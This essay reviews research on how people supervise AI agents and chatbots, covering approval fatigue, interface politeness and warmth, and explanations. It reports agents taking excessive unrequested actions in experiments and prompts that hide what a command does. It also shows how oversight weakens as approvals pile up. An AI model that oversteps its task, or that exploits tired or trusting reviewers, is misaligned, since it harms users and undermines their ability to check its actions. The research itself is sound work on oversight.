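In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, and seven of them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what it had been asked to do. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and approved 94.1% of the ones the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

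These participants caught a far larger share of unwanted actions than the testers did, for at least three possible reasons. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. There were only 18 prompts. And more than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

The excessive actions weren't all clear mistakes, either. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the help. Only 12 let it read private messages. So the catch rate partly reflects what people wanted, whereas the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were ones nobody should have approved.

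### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many users eventually stop answering prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

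Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise the agent as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, users can turn off the prompts and still oversee the agent, and those who would have clicked "yes" regardless lose little protection.

Interruptions may rise partly because users who have turned off prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, though, and have to interrupt it instead. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. And people who trusted the agent from the start may be the ones who stay for 750 sessions.

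Watching the agent also works better when its actions can be undone. A programmer can often interrupt the agent and reverse a bad edit, but a user can't take back an email once the agent has sent it to a client.

### Trust, fatigue or not understanding the question

A user might approve a bad action because she trusts the agent, because she is tired of being asked, or because she can't tell that the action is bad. Each cause would produce a different pattern of approvals.

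| Explanation | Refusals early in a session | Refusals as prompts pile up | What should increase refusals of bad actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the agent | Depend on the agent's reputation | Fall while the agent seems to do well | Seeing the agent make a mistake |
| Approval fatigue | Frequent, unless people bring the habit with them | Fall however well the agent does | Fewer prompts, or a break |
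| Inability to judge | Rare | Stay about the same | A clearer description, or a more expert user |

Testers' inability to understand the commands can't explain why refusals in Anthropic's study fell from 17% to 5%, since the commands presumably didn't become harder to understand. Fatigue or trust could explain the fall, because each harmless prompt requires another click and gives testers more evidence that the agent is safe. The figures may also exaggerate the decline, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomly assigned the position of the dangerous command.

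The low starting point is harder to explain. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before many prompts could have worn them down. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands. It is unclear how expert they were, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). Or they may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other software, as Böhme and Köpsell's users seem to have done. If so, people can have approval fatigue before an agent asks its first question.

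Programmers' own accounts support all three explanations. *Let the Agent Do It?* asked 107 people who work in software how they handle permission requests. They could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

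Trust clearly plays some part, since 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably. But 62.6% of the wider group of 115 had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. If many people have such doubts and still approve by default, approving without checking is poor evidence of trust. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of plans, which is further evidence that they don't simply trust whatever it proposes.

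In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate trust from fatigue over a longer period by studying 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents before it was added to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general.

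Yu and colleagues think habituation explains their results better than trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that people who had come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. This isn't very convincing, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on, and it is reasonable to inspect a reliable colleague's work less closely. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so the agents may have improved.

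The evidence that people can't judge some requests is more direct. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. Another 80 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These reports don't show how often such problems occur, but they show how even a careful reader could approve the wrong thing.

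Agents also ask for approval often enough that people could tire of checking. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, they found no way to approve actions in advance. They warn that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them.

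But fewer prompts didn't improve protection in Yan's experiment. In one group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, so participants answered 10 prompts, seven of them about excessive actions. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who answered all 18 prompts. This also counts somewhat against the idea that a rare prompt works as a warning, although going from 18 prompts to 10 is a small change and participants had little time to learn what a prompt meant.

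A third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow it, ask about it or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about excessive actions, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% for people who had set no rules. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rules determined which actions they were asked about. But the agent also asked about 56 excessive actions that participants had earlier said it should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

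Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, since people in this group answered only about 11 prompts each. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, as the tick boxes may have done in the privacy experiments, but Yan didn't test this. All three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between them, even though the group with rules stopped the fewest excessive actions.

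Approval fatigue seems to best explain why people refuse less often as they see more prompts. The low refusal rate at the start probably comes from both old habits and commands that people can't easily judge. An experiment could test for fatigue by giving some testers a break after 50 prompts. If their refusal rate rose again even though the agent's record hadn't changed, fatigue would be a better explanation than trust.

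### When the user rarely refuses

With a user who always answers correctly, Horvitz's rule made asking the best choice over a wide range. As before, suppose that a wanted action is worth 10, an unwanted one costs 50, a question costs 2, and p is the probability that the user wants the action. If she approves every wanted action but catches only 13.6% of unwanted ones, 86.4% of the unwanted ones still go ahead, and

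EU(ask) = 10p − 50 × 0.864 × (1 − p) − 2 = 53.2p − 45.2

Acting is still worth 60p − 50. Asking is better than acting only when p is below about 0.71, and better than doing nothing only when p is above about 0.85. No value of p meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice, which was also true for users of the plain assistant. At p = 0.9, for example, asking is worth about 2.7 and acting is worth 4.

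Asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of p, unless this user catches at least 24% of unwanted actions. Even if the harm from an unwanted action were 500 instead of 50, she would have to catch more than 20%, because when an action could do that much harm and the user catches so few unwanted actions, the agent would usually do better to drop it. With the figures from the people in Yan's study who answered every prompt, however, asking is best when p is between about 0.75 and 0.91.

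The result is more sensitive to how much of a burden each question is. When the user catches 13.6% of unwanted actions, asking would be the best choice for some values of p if the burden of a question were below about 1.1. The burden of a quick click may well be lower than that. But the limit falls as the user tires, from about 1.4 when she catches 17% of unwanted actions to about 0.4 when she catches 5%.

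Horvitz's rule also applies to each question separately. If fatigue causes the decline, every question about a harmless action makes the user a little less likely to catch the next harmful action. For example, a user who has been asked to approve reading a file would be slightly less likely to notice a wrong price when the agent later asks to send an email.

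## Do politeness and warmth make up for poor performance?

Research on "automation etiquette", or how considerately an automated system interacts with its users, comes closer to a fair test than the experiments on permission requests did. Three experiments varied both an assistant's manners and its reliability (80% or 60%). In the first, good manners seemed to make up for almost all of the difference in reliability. In the other two, people often performed better with a rude assistant.

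### An assistant that kept interrupting

In 2004 Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller published *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, about machines that do critical work and make little attempt to seem like people. In their experiment, 16 people, some of them pilots, diagnosed engine faults in a flight simulator with the help of an automated aid. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, reports that participants performed better and trusted the aid more when it had good etiquette. They performed nearly as well with a well-mannered aid that was 60% reliable as with an ill-mannered one that was 80% reliable.

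The two versions, which Guyton calls polite and rude, differed mainly in timing. The aid with good etiquette was patient and didn't interrupt. The other interrupted repeatedly, as de Visser, Shaw and colleagues explain in *Could you be a little nicer?* (2009). Even polite interruptions distract people, so they may have diagnosed faults better with the patient aid simply because they could concentrate.

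The results support this explanation, because good etiquette helped people work with the less reliable aid too. If it had only made people readier to accept advice, it should have helped much more when the advice was usually right. In the made-up example from earlier, readier acceptance raises correct decisions from 72 to about 77 per 100 when the assistant is right 80% of the time, but leaves them at about 64 when it is right 60% of the time.

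It is also unclear whether participants overtrusted the patient aid. Its advice was no more accurate, so they were wrong if they thought it was. But they performed better with it, so some extra trust in working with it was justified. With only 16 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

By this standard, an agent that often asks for permission has bad etiquette. Guyton defines good etiquette as doing what suits the situation, which isn't always polite or nice. An email agent has good etiquette if it waits until its user has finished a phone call and then shows her three drafts together, and bad etiquette if it interrupts the call three times to ask "Would you mind if I sent this?" The 2004 result therefore supports timing permission requests well, but offers little evidence about how to word them.

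### Better results with a rude assistant

Five years later, de Visser, Parasuraman and colleagues tested tone directly. In their experiment, 14 people monitored unmanned vehicles in a firefighting simulation and sent them to rescue locations. An assistant with either a friendly or a rude voice recommended where to send each vehicle. Participants were more accurate when the voice was rude.

They were also least aware of what was going on in the simulation when the assistant was friendly and only 60% reliable. This is consistent with friendliness making people less watchful, and it happened with the assistant they most needed to watch. But the results are preliminary, and 14 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

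Guyton's own experiment was much larger. He recruited 208 students and analysed results from 204. Some played a taxi dispatcher matching taxis with the nearest customers, and others played a military commander matching friendly units with the nearest enemy units. They had ten seconds for each decision. An automated aid listed the possible pairs, sometimes in random order and sometimes with the best pair first.

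After each decision, participants learned from a message whether they had been right. The polite version praised right answers and apologised for delivering bad news. The rude version only confirmed right answers and responded to mistakes with messages such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

Politeness made no difference to total trust, which averaged about 223 in both groups on a scale from 40 to 400. Reliability did matter. Trust averaged 232 for the 80% reliable aid and 214 for the 60% reliable aid. The study can't quite rule out an effect of politeness as large as that 18-point gap.

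Where accuracy differed, it was higher with the rude messages. When the aid put the best pair first, people who received rude messages chose correctly 73.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for those who received polite ones. Making the aid 20 percentage points more reliable had about the same benefit, raising accuracy from 64.8% to 67.2% across both kinds of list. The advantage of rude messages in this experiment is the reverse of what Parasuraman and Miller found.

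The benefit of rudeness could still be due to chance. Guyton appears to have analysed each person's four blocks of trials as if four different people had completed them, which makes small differences between groups look more certain than they are. The rude messages were also shorter, and those about mistakes appeared in red with exclamation marks, so they may have worked by catching people's attention.

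People who received rude messages also found the work more demanding and were less confident that they could manage without the aid (62.8 out of 100, compared with 66.7 for those who received polite messages). Guyton counts the higher figure as greater trust in the aid. But being confident of managing without an aid is not the same as trusting it, and may even be a reason to use it less.

People who received rude messages said they relied more on the aid when it put the best pair first (59.8, compared with 53). The later journal version, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), reports that bad etiquette can increase automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically. This is likely because blame makes people doubt themselves, so they rely more on the machine.

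This complicates the view that courtesies inflate trust. If rudeness can increase reliance by undermining people's confidence, making a system less polite won't necessarily make its users more careful. However, Guyton's messages commented on decisions people had already made. A blunt permission request doesn't blame anyone, so it may not have the same effect.

### Robots that don't impose

Politeness has a clearer effect on whether people enjoy using a machine. In a series of eight experiments, 203 younger and older adults watched or used a robot that set a table. Some had a robot arm and others a small wheeled robot. Each person saw the robot behave at three levels of politeness:

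- At the lowest level, the robot followed no rules of politeness, though it wasn't openly rude.
- At the middle level, it followed one rule: don't impose on people, at least not without asking their permission first.
- At the highest level, it also gave people options and was friendly.

People enjoyed each level of the robot's politeness more than the one below. They also trusted the robot more at the middle level than at the lowest, but adding options and friendliness didn't reliably raise trust further. It seems that people trusted the robot more because it didn't impose on them, and that the rest of its politeness mainly made it more pleasant.

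Not everyone wanted the extra politeness. About 76% of the younger adults preferred the most polite behaviour, compared with 49% of the older adults. Another 27% of the older adults preferred the least polite behaviour.

The middle level is close to a permission request, so this is some evidence that asking raises trust. The travel chatbot that asked for confirmation had no such effect, perhaps because each participant in that experiment used only one chatbot. In this study, participants saw and rated all three levels in turn in one session, which makes differences stand out and may let them guess what the researchers are looking for. The researchers didn't vary how well the robots did their job, so the higher ratings don't show overtrust.

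It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. In a virtual-reality experiment with 57 people, Babel and colleagues found that participants rated a robot's polite strategies as more trustworthy than commands in the first trial, but not in the second. This fits the idea from research on fair procedures that people judge by manners until they have better evidence. But two trials are too few to establish a trend, and with only 57 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in the second.

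### Warm answers to difficult questions

One of the chatbot experiments, unlike most of the robot experiments, measured how often people accepted wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of its suggestions were wrong. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants.

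Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. The researchers made the warm answers by adding emojis, emotional words, a friendly ending and the opening "Amazing question!" to the neutral ones, keeping the facts the same. Participants earned a small bonus for right answers and could search the web or ask another chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The table shows how warmth changed the odds of each outcome, calculated from the paper's estimates. A figure of 1 would mean no effect.

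| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Opening any website other than an AI tool | 0.55 | 0.1 to 3.1 |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a chatbot's wrong answer (p = 0.030). For example, someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

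In the study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth had a significant effect when the chatbot was wrong. The effect was almost as large when it was right, but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). They emphasise the difference in significance, but the two results are better read together. Warmth seems to have made people readier to accept any answer, without making them noticeably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The made-up example of the courteous assistant shows the same pattern, with effects of similar size.

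Agreeing more with wrong answers might lead people to get fewer questions right. The estimate is in that direction, but it is too imprecise to be sure. Each question also had four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. Accepting the chatbot's answer would not have lowered their scores.

The experiment provides even less evidence about whether warmth discourages checking. Its estimates are compatible with a large decrease or a large increase in checking, because checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open one. Opening more ordinary websites did not predict better answers.

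The main result also needs some caution because the researchers adjusted for ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers. Participants rated their trust in chatbots and how hard each question seemed for the chatbot. If warmth influenced these ratings, the adjustment could have made the effect of warmth look larger or smaller than it was. Some of the questions also had debatable answers. One asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The official answer was 2009, for France, and the answer counted as wrong was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis.

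### A warm assistant that argues with experts

The same researchers found no such effect when they asked people to reconsider a decision. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

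The assistant had four versions, which all used the same arguments. They differed in whether the assistant was warm, with greetings, emojis and praise for participants' questions, and in whether it explained the arguments with analogies from participants' work, studies or hobbies.

With every version, between 38% and 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, or 54% to 60% of those who had approved it at first. Warmth had no significant effect on these decisions (p = 0.607) or on trust. The personal analogies, alone or combined with warmth, didn't significantly affect the decisions either.

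Warmth made the assistant less persuasive when it didn't use personal analogies. The warm assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts by about seven points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral one did. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. When the warm assistant did use personal analogies, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

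The researchers measured both trust in the assistant's competence and emotional trust. Only trust in its competence predicted whether people rejected the budget, and the link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21). But participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant highly because they had just followed its advice. People who said they knew more about AI were also more likely to reject the budget, even though they trusted the assistant's competence less, while more agreeable people were less likely to reject it.

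The high rate of switching shows that the assistant influenced people, but not that they relied on it too much, because the budget had no correct answer. Participants had also heard only the experts' side before they used the assistant, and changing one's mind after hearing the other side can be reasonable. No comparison group read the same arguments without an assistant.

### Why the two chatbot experiments disagree

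An effect as large as the one in the quiz would have raised the rate of switching from about 57% to about 73% among people who had first approved the budget. The second experiment would probably have detected a difference that big, but it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

One explanation is that warmth matters when people don't know what to believe. In the quiz, a web search could turn up several conflicting answers, and a friendly tone may have been enough to sway people. In the flood experiment, people could consider arguments that were the same whatever the tone. Yazan and colleagues add that a wrong decision about an imaginary city had no personal consequences, so people may not have felt very uncertain. The quiz result may also have been due to chance, since it was one of several tests and its p-value was not far below the usual threshold for significance.

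Both experiments compared warm chatbots with neutral ones, not cold ones. People rated even the neutral chatbots above the middle of the warmth scale (4.78 out of 7 in the quiz and 4.49 in the flood experiment). If a neutral chatbot already gets most of the benefit of seeming friendly, adding emojis may change little, and a comparison with a curt chatbot might show a larger difference. Training a model to be warm is different because it can also change what the model says. Here the researchers kept the facts and arguments the same, although the warm chatbots flattered people a little by praising their questions.

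### Liking, trust ratings and accepted errors

The evidence is strongest that politeness makes people like a system. People enjoyed polite robots more, and polite messages made the tasks in Guyton's study feel less demanding. But a system that people like more doesn't necessarily help them more. In another experiment, people disliked a rude robot exercise trainer but performed better with it.

The effect on trust ratings is less consistent. Trust rose with the patient flight aid and with robots that didn't impose, but not with Guyton's polite messages or the warm assistant in the flood experiment. Experience with the aid may explain some of this difference. Guyton's participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could judge the aid by its record, and their trust depended on its reliability rather than its politeness. But experience can't explain all of it,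 because people in the flood experiment had no such record and warmth still didn't raise their trust.

The quiz provides the best evidence on accepting errors, because it recorded people's responses to right and wrong answers separately. It suggests that warmth can make people accept more mistakes, even if they don't notice its influence. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of the 199 participants mentioned its warmth, and four of those seven mentioned it as a negative.

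If the quiz's estimate is right, a user who accepts half of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about ten of the 15 wrong answers that a warm chatbot gives in every 100. She would accept as many from a neutral chatbot that is wrong 20 times in 100, so the warm wording would cancel out the benefit of the warm chatbot's better accuracy. At the low end of the confidence interval, however, she would accept only 52% of the warm chatbot's wrong answers, and its tone would hardly matter.

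## Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

People can use an AI's reasons, but not its friendly tone, to judge whether an answer is right. Suppose the email agent asks, "Shall I send this? I've chosen the price that suits this client best." This is polite, but it doesn't help the user check the price, because the agent could write the same thing about a wrong one. If it writes, "I took the price from last year's list," the user knows where the price came from and can spot the mistake.

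Most explanations are partly a courtesy, which may make people more willing to accept any answer, and partly evidence, which can help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

The best-known evidence that a reason can work without giving any information comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). At a university library in New York, an experimenter asked 120 people about to use the photocopier to let the experimenter go first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

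| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours by habit when they hear anything that sounds like a reason, but consider the reason when the favour is larger. If so, users may approve an AI agent's permission requests without considering the reasons given. Approving takes one click whether the agent is renaming a file or emailing a client, so every approval may seem like a small favour.

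The evidence is thin, though, because the effect of the empty reason depends on five people, and one of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), estimates the effect for small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. Across small and large favours, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so real reasons worked better overall.

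Folkes reported a partial replication in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), also at copying machines. People were less likely to agree when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is probably true but much weaker than the claim the original study is famous for.

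### Empty explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested placebic, or empty, explanations in a mock-up of a meal-planning app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app used her details to work out her calorie needs, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

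Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine people who saw placebic explanations agreed, as did all ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

This looks like the photocopier result, but one of the placebic explanations included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. Anyone who believed this claim had a reason to choose the salad, and people who saw no explanations apparently didn't see it. Choosing the salad also wasn't clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if avoiding it would slow her progress much. With ten people per group, a difference between none and four could be chance.

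Other experiments suggest that people notice what an explanation contains and don't trust an AI just because it gives one. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), an AI predicted whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Some people were given plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI worked, and fewer of them followed it.

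Even when explanations are real, they raise trust ratings in some studies and lower them in others. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores rose whether the explanations were rules, pictures or text. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations lowered trust compared with none, perhaps because they were too long or complex. That system was trustworthy, so the explanations made people's trust less accurate. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations reduced trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time and made no difference to trust in one that was right 3% of the time, which people could see for themselves was bad. These ratings don't show which answers people accepted, so we can't tell from them whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

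### Decision aids that explain themselves

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured decisions instead. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI, about as accurate as the participants, recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the words that most influenced the AI or, for the logic questions, gave a short argument written by a person.

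Explanations made almost no difference overall. With beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. But when the AI explained only its recommended answer, people did better if that answer was right and, for beer reviews and logic questions, worse if it was wrong. Each review had only two possible labels, so people who did worse when the AI was wrong were accepting more of its mistakes. One would expect this if explanations worked mainly as a courtesy.

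Book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved people's results on them by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could already see the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so seeing the AI make obvious errors may have led them to rely on it less.

Participants' comments about the highlighting help explain the other results. About 30% of those who mentioned using it said it let them get through the reviews faster. But the highlighted words were the ones that supported the AI's answer, so someone who read only those words would probably agree with it even when the AI was wrong.

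The researchers also had the AI argue for its second choice when it was unsure. People then agreed with it less on those items, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Someone who doubts an answer still has to find the right one. This approach also can't help when the AI is confident but wrong.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general impression of the AI's competence instead of studying each explanation. The researchers therefore tested "cognitive forcing", designing a system so that people have to think before they can follow its advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. An AI suggested what to replace and gave an explanation, and its suggestions were correct for 75% of the meals.

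Some people saw the suggestion immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The figures below show how often people chose the AI's ingredient, and they combine the three designs because all three worked about equally well. The figures for right suggestions are estimates calculated from people's overall accuracy.

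| How people saw the suggestion | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately, with an explanation | about 72% | 64% |
| With cognitive forcing and an explanation | about 67% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced their acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points and of right ones by only about five. In the earlier signal detection terms, d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so people became more cautious and also better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed (56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing), because most suggestions were right and people accepted those slightly less often.

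Much of the overreliance remained even with forcing. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 27% with forcing and 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately. The experiment also can't show what the explanations contributed, because nobody saw suggestions without them.

People found the forcing designs more complex, and Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs people rated worst reduced overreliance the most. This is a problem for companies that sell agents, because users may dislike a permission request that works well. For example, an email agent could ask its user to type the price she expects before it shows her the draft. If she knew the right price, she would catch a wrong one almost every time, but she might well switch to an agent that didn't ask.

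### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Chatbots explain their answers without being asked and write fluently whether or not they are right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

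| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values, calculated here from the acceptance rates, start below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore looked more plausible than its right ones.

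Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about nine percentage points and of wrong answers by about seven, averaged over answers with and without sources. They therefore did little to help people tell the two apart. People also rated the explanations for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones. Without sources, the average rating for how well Theta justified its answer was 5.51 out of 7 when it was wrong and 5.52 when it was right.

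Sources did better, on their own raising acceptance of right answers by six points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People accepted 63% of wrong answers when they opened a link, compared with 76% when they had links and ignored them. They also accepted more right answers when they opened one (82% compared with 75%). Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

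Kim and colleagues found that these sources were unusually good. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader could discover that a source contradicted the chatbot. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible to them. Links to irrelevant or unreliable pages would make an answer look just as authoritative without helping readers catch its mistakes.

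Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, and the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so the difference may partly be due to those three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

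### Fitting the explanation to the user

If explanations mostly make people more willing to accept an answer, they should help people who trust a system too little and harm people who trust it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems, first deciding alone and then seeing an AI's advice. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

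When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high and 8% if their trust was lower. They accepted only 32% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 60% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI add an argument for its answer when a participant's trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this first with a simulated AI and then with a real language model answering science questions. With the language model, when trust was low, people accepted 56% of the right answers they had initially disagreed with, up from 35%. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with, down from 56%. In the low-trust and high-trust cases combined, the share of correct final decisions rose from 58% to 68%, though only 30 people used each version.

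Showing supporting arguments all the time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. That fits the idea that such arguments push people towards acceptance whether or not they need the push. It also means the AI may have achieved the improvement by making sceptical people more accepting and trusting people less so, without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes.

Extra time may have contributed too, because people shown a supporting argument had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no new information, reduced overreliance among people with high trust. A message claiming that the AI was thinking didn't help people with low trust.

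An ordinary agent would have trouble copying this approach because it rarely gets immediate feedback on whether its advice was right and has no direct measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interaction so far, but their best estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.5.

### What people question in ordinary conversations

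In everyday use, chatbots appeal to authority far more often than they give sources that people can check. Biswas and Lin found phrases such as "research shows" or "according to experts" in 31.9% of the answers they analysed, and a written web address in only 1.33%. Their detector for such phrases was wrong about a third of the time, but after correcting for that, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to one. Some links may also have been lost when people exported or shared their conversations.

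Users questioned 28.7% of the chatbots' claims and recommendations, by asking for support or disputing the answer. They were somewhat more likely to do so when the answer expressed uncertainty, and much more likely when it contained a link. Links may have helped people find mistakes, but people who were already suspicious may also have asked for links, and the records don't show which happened.

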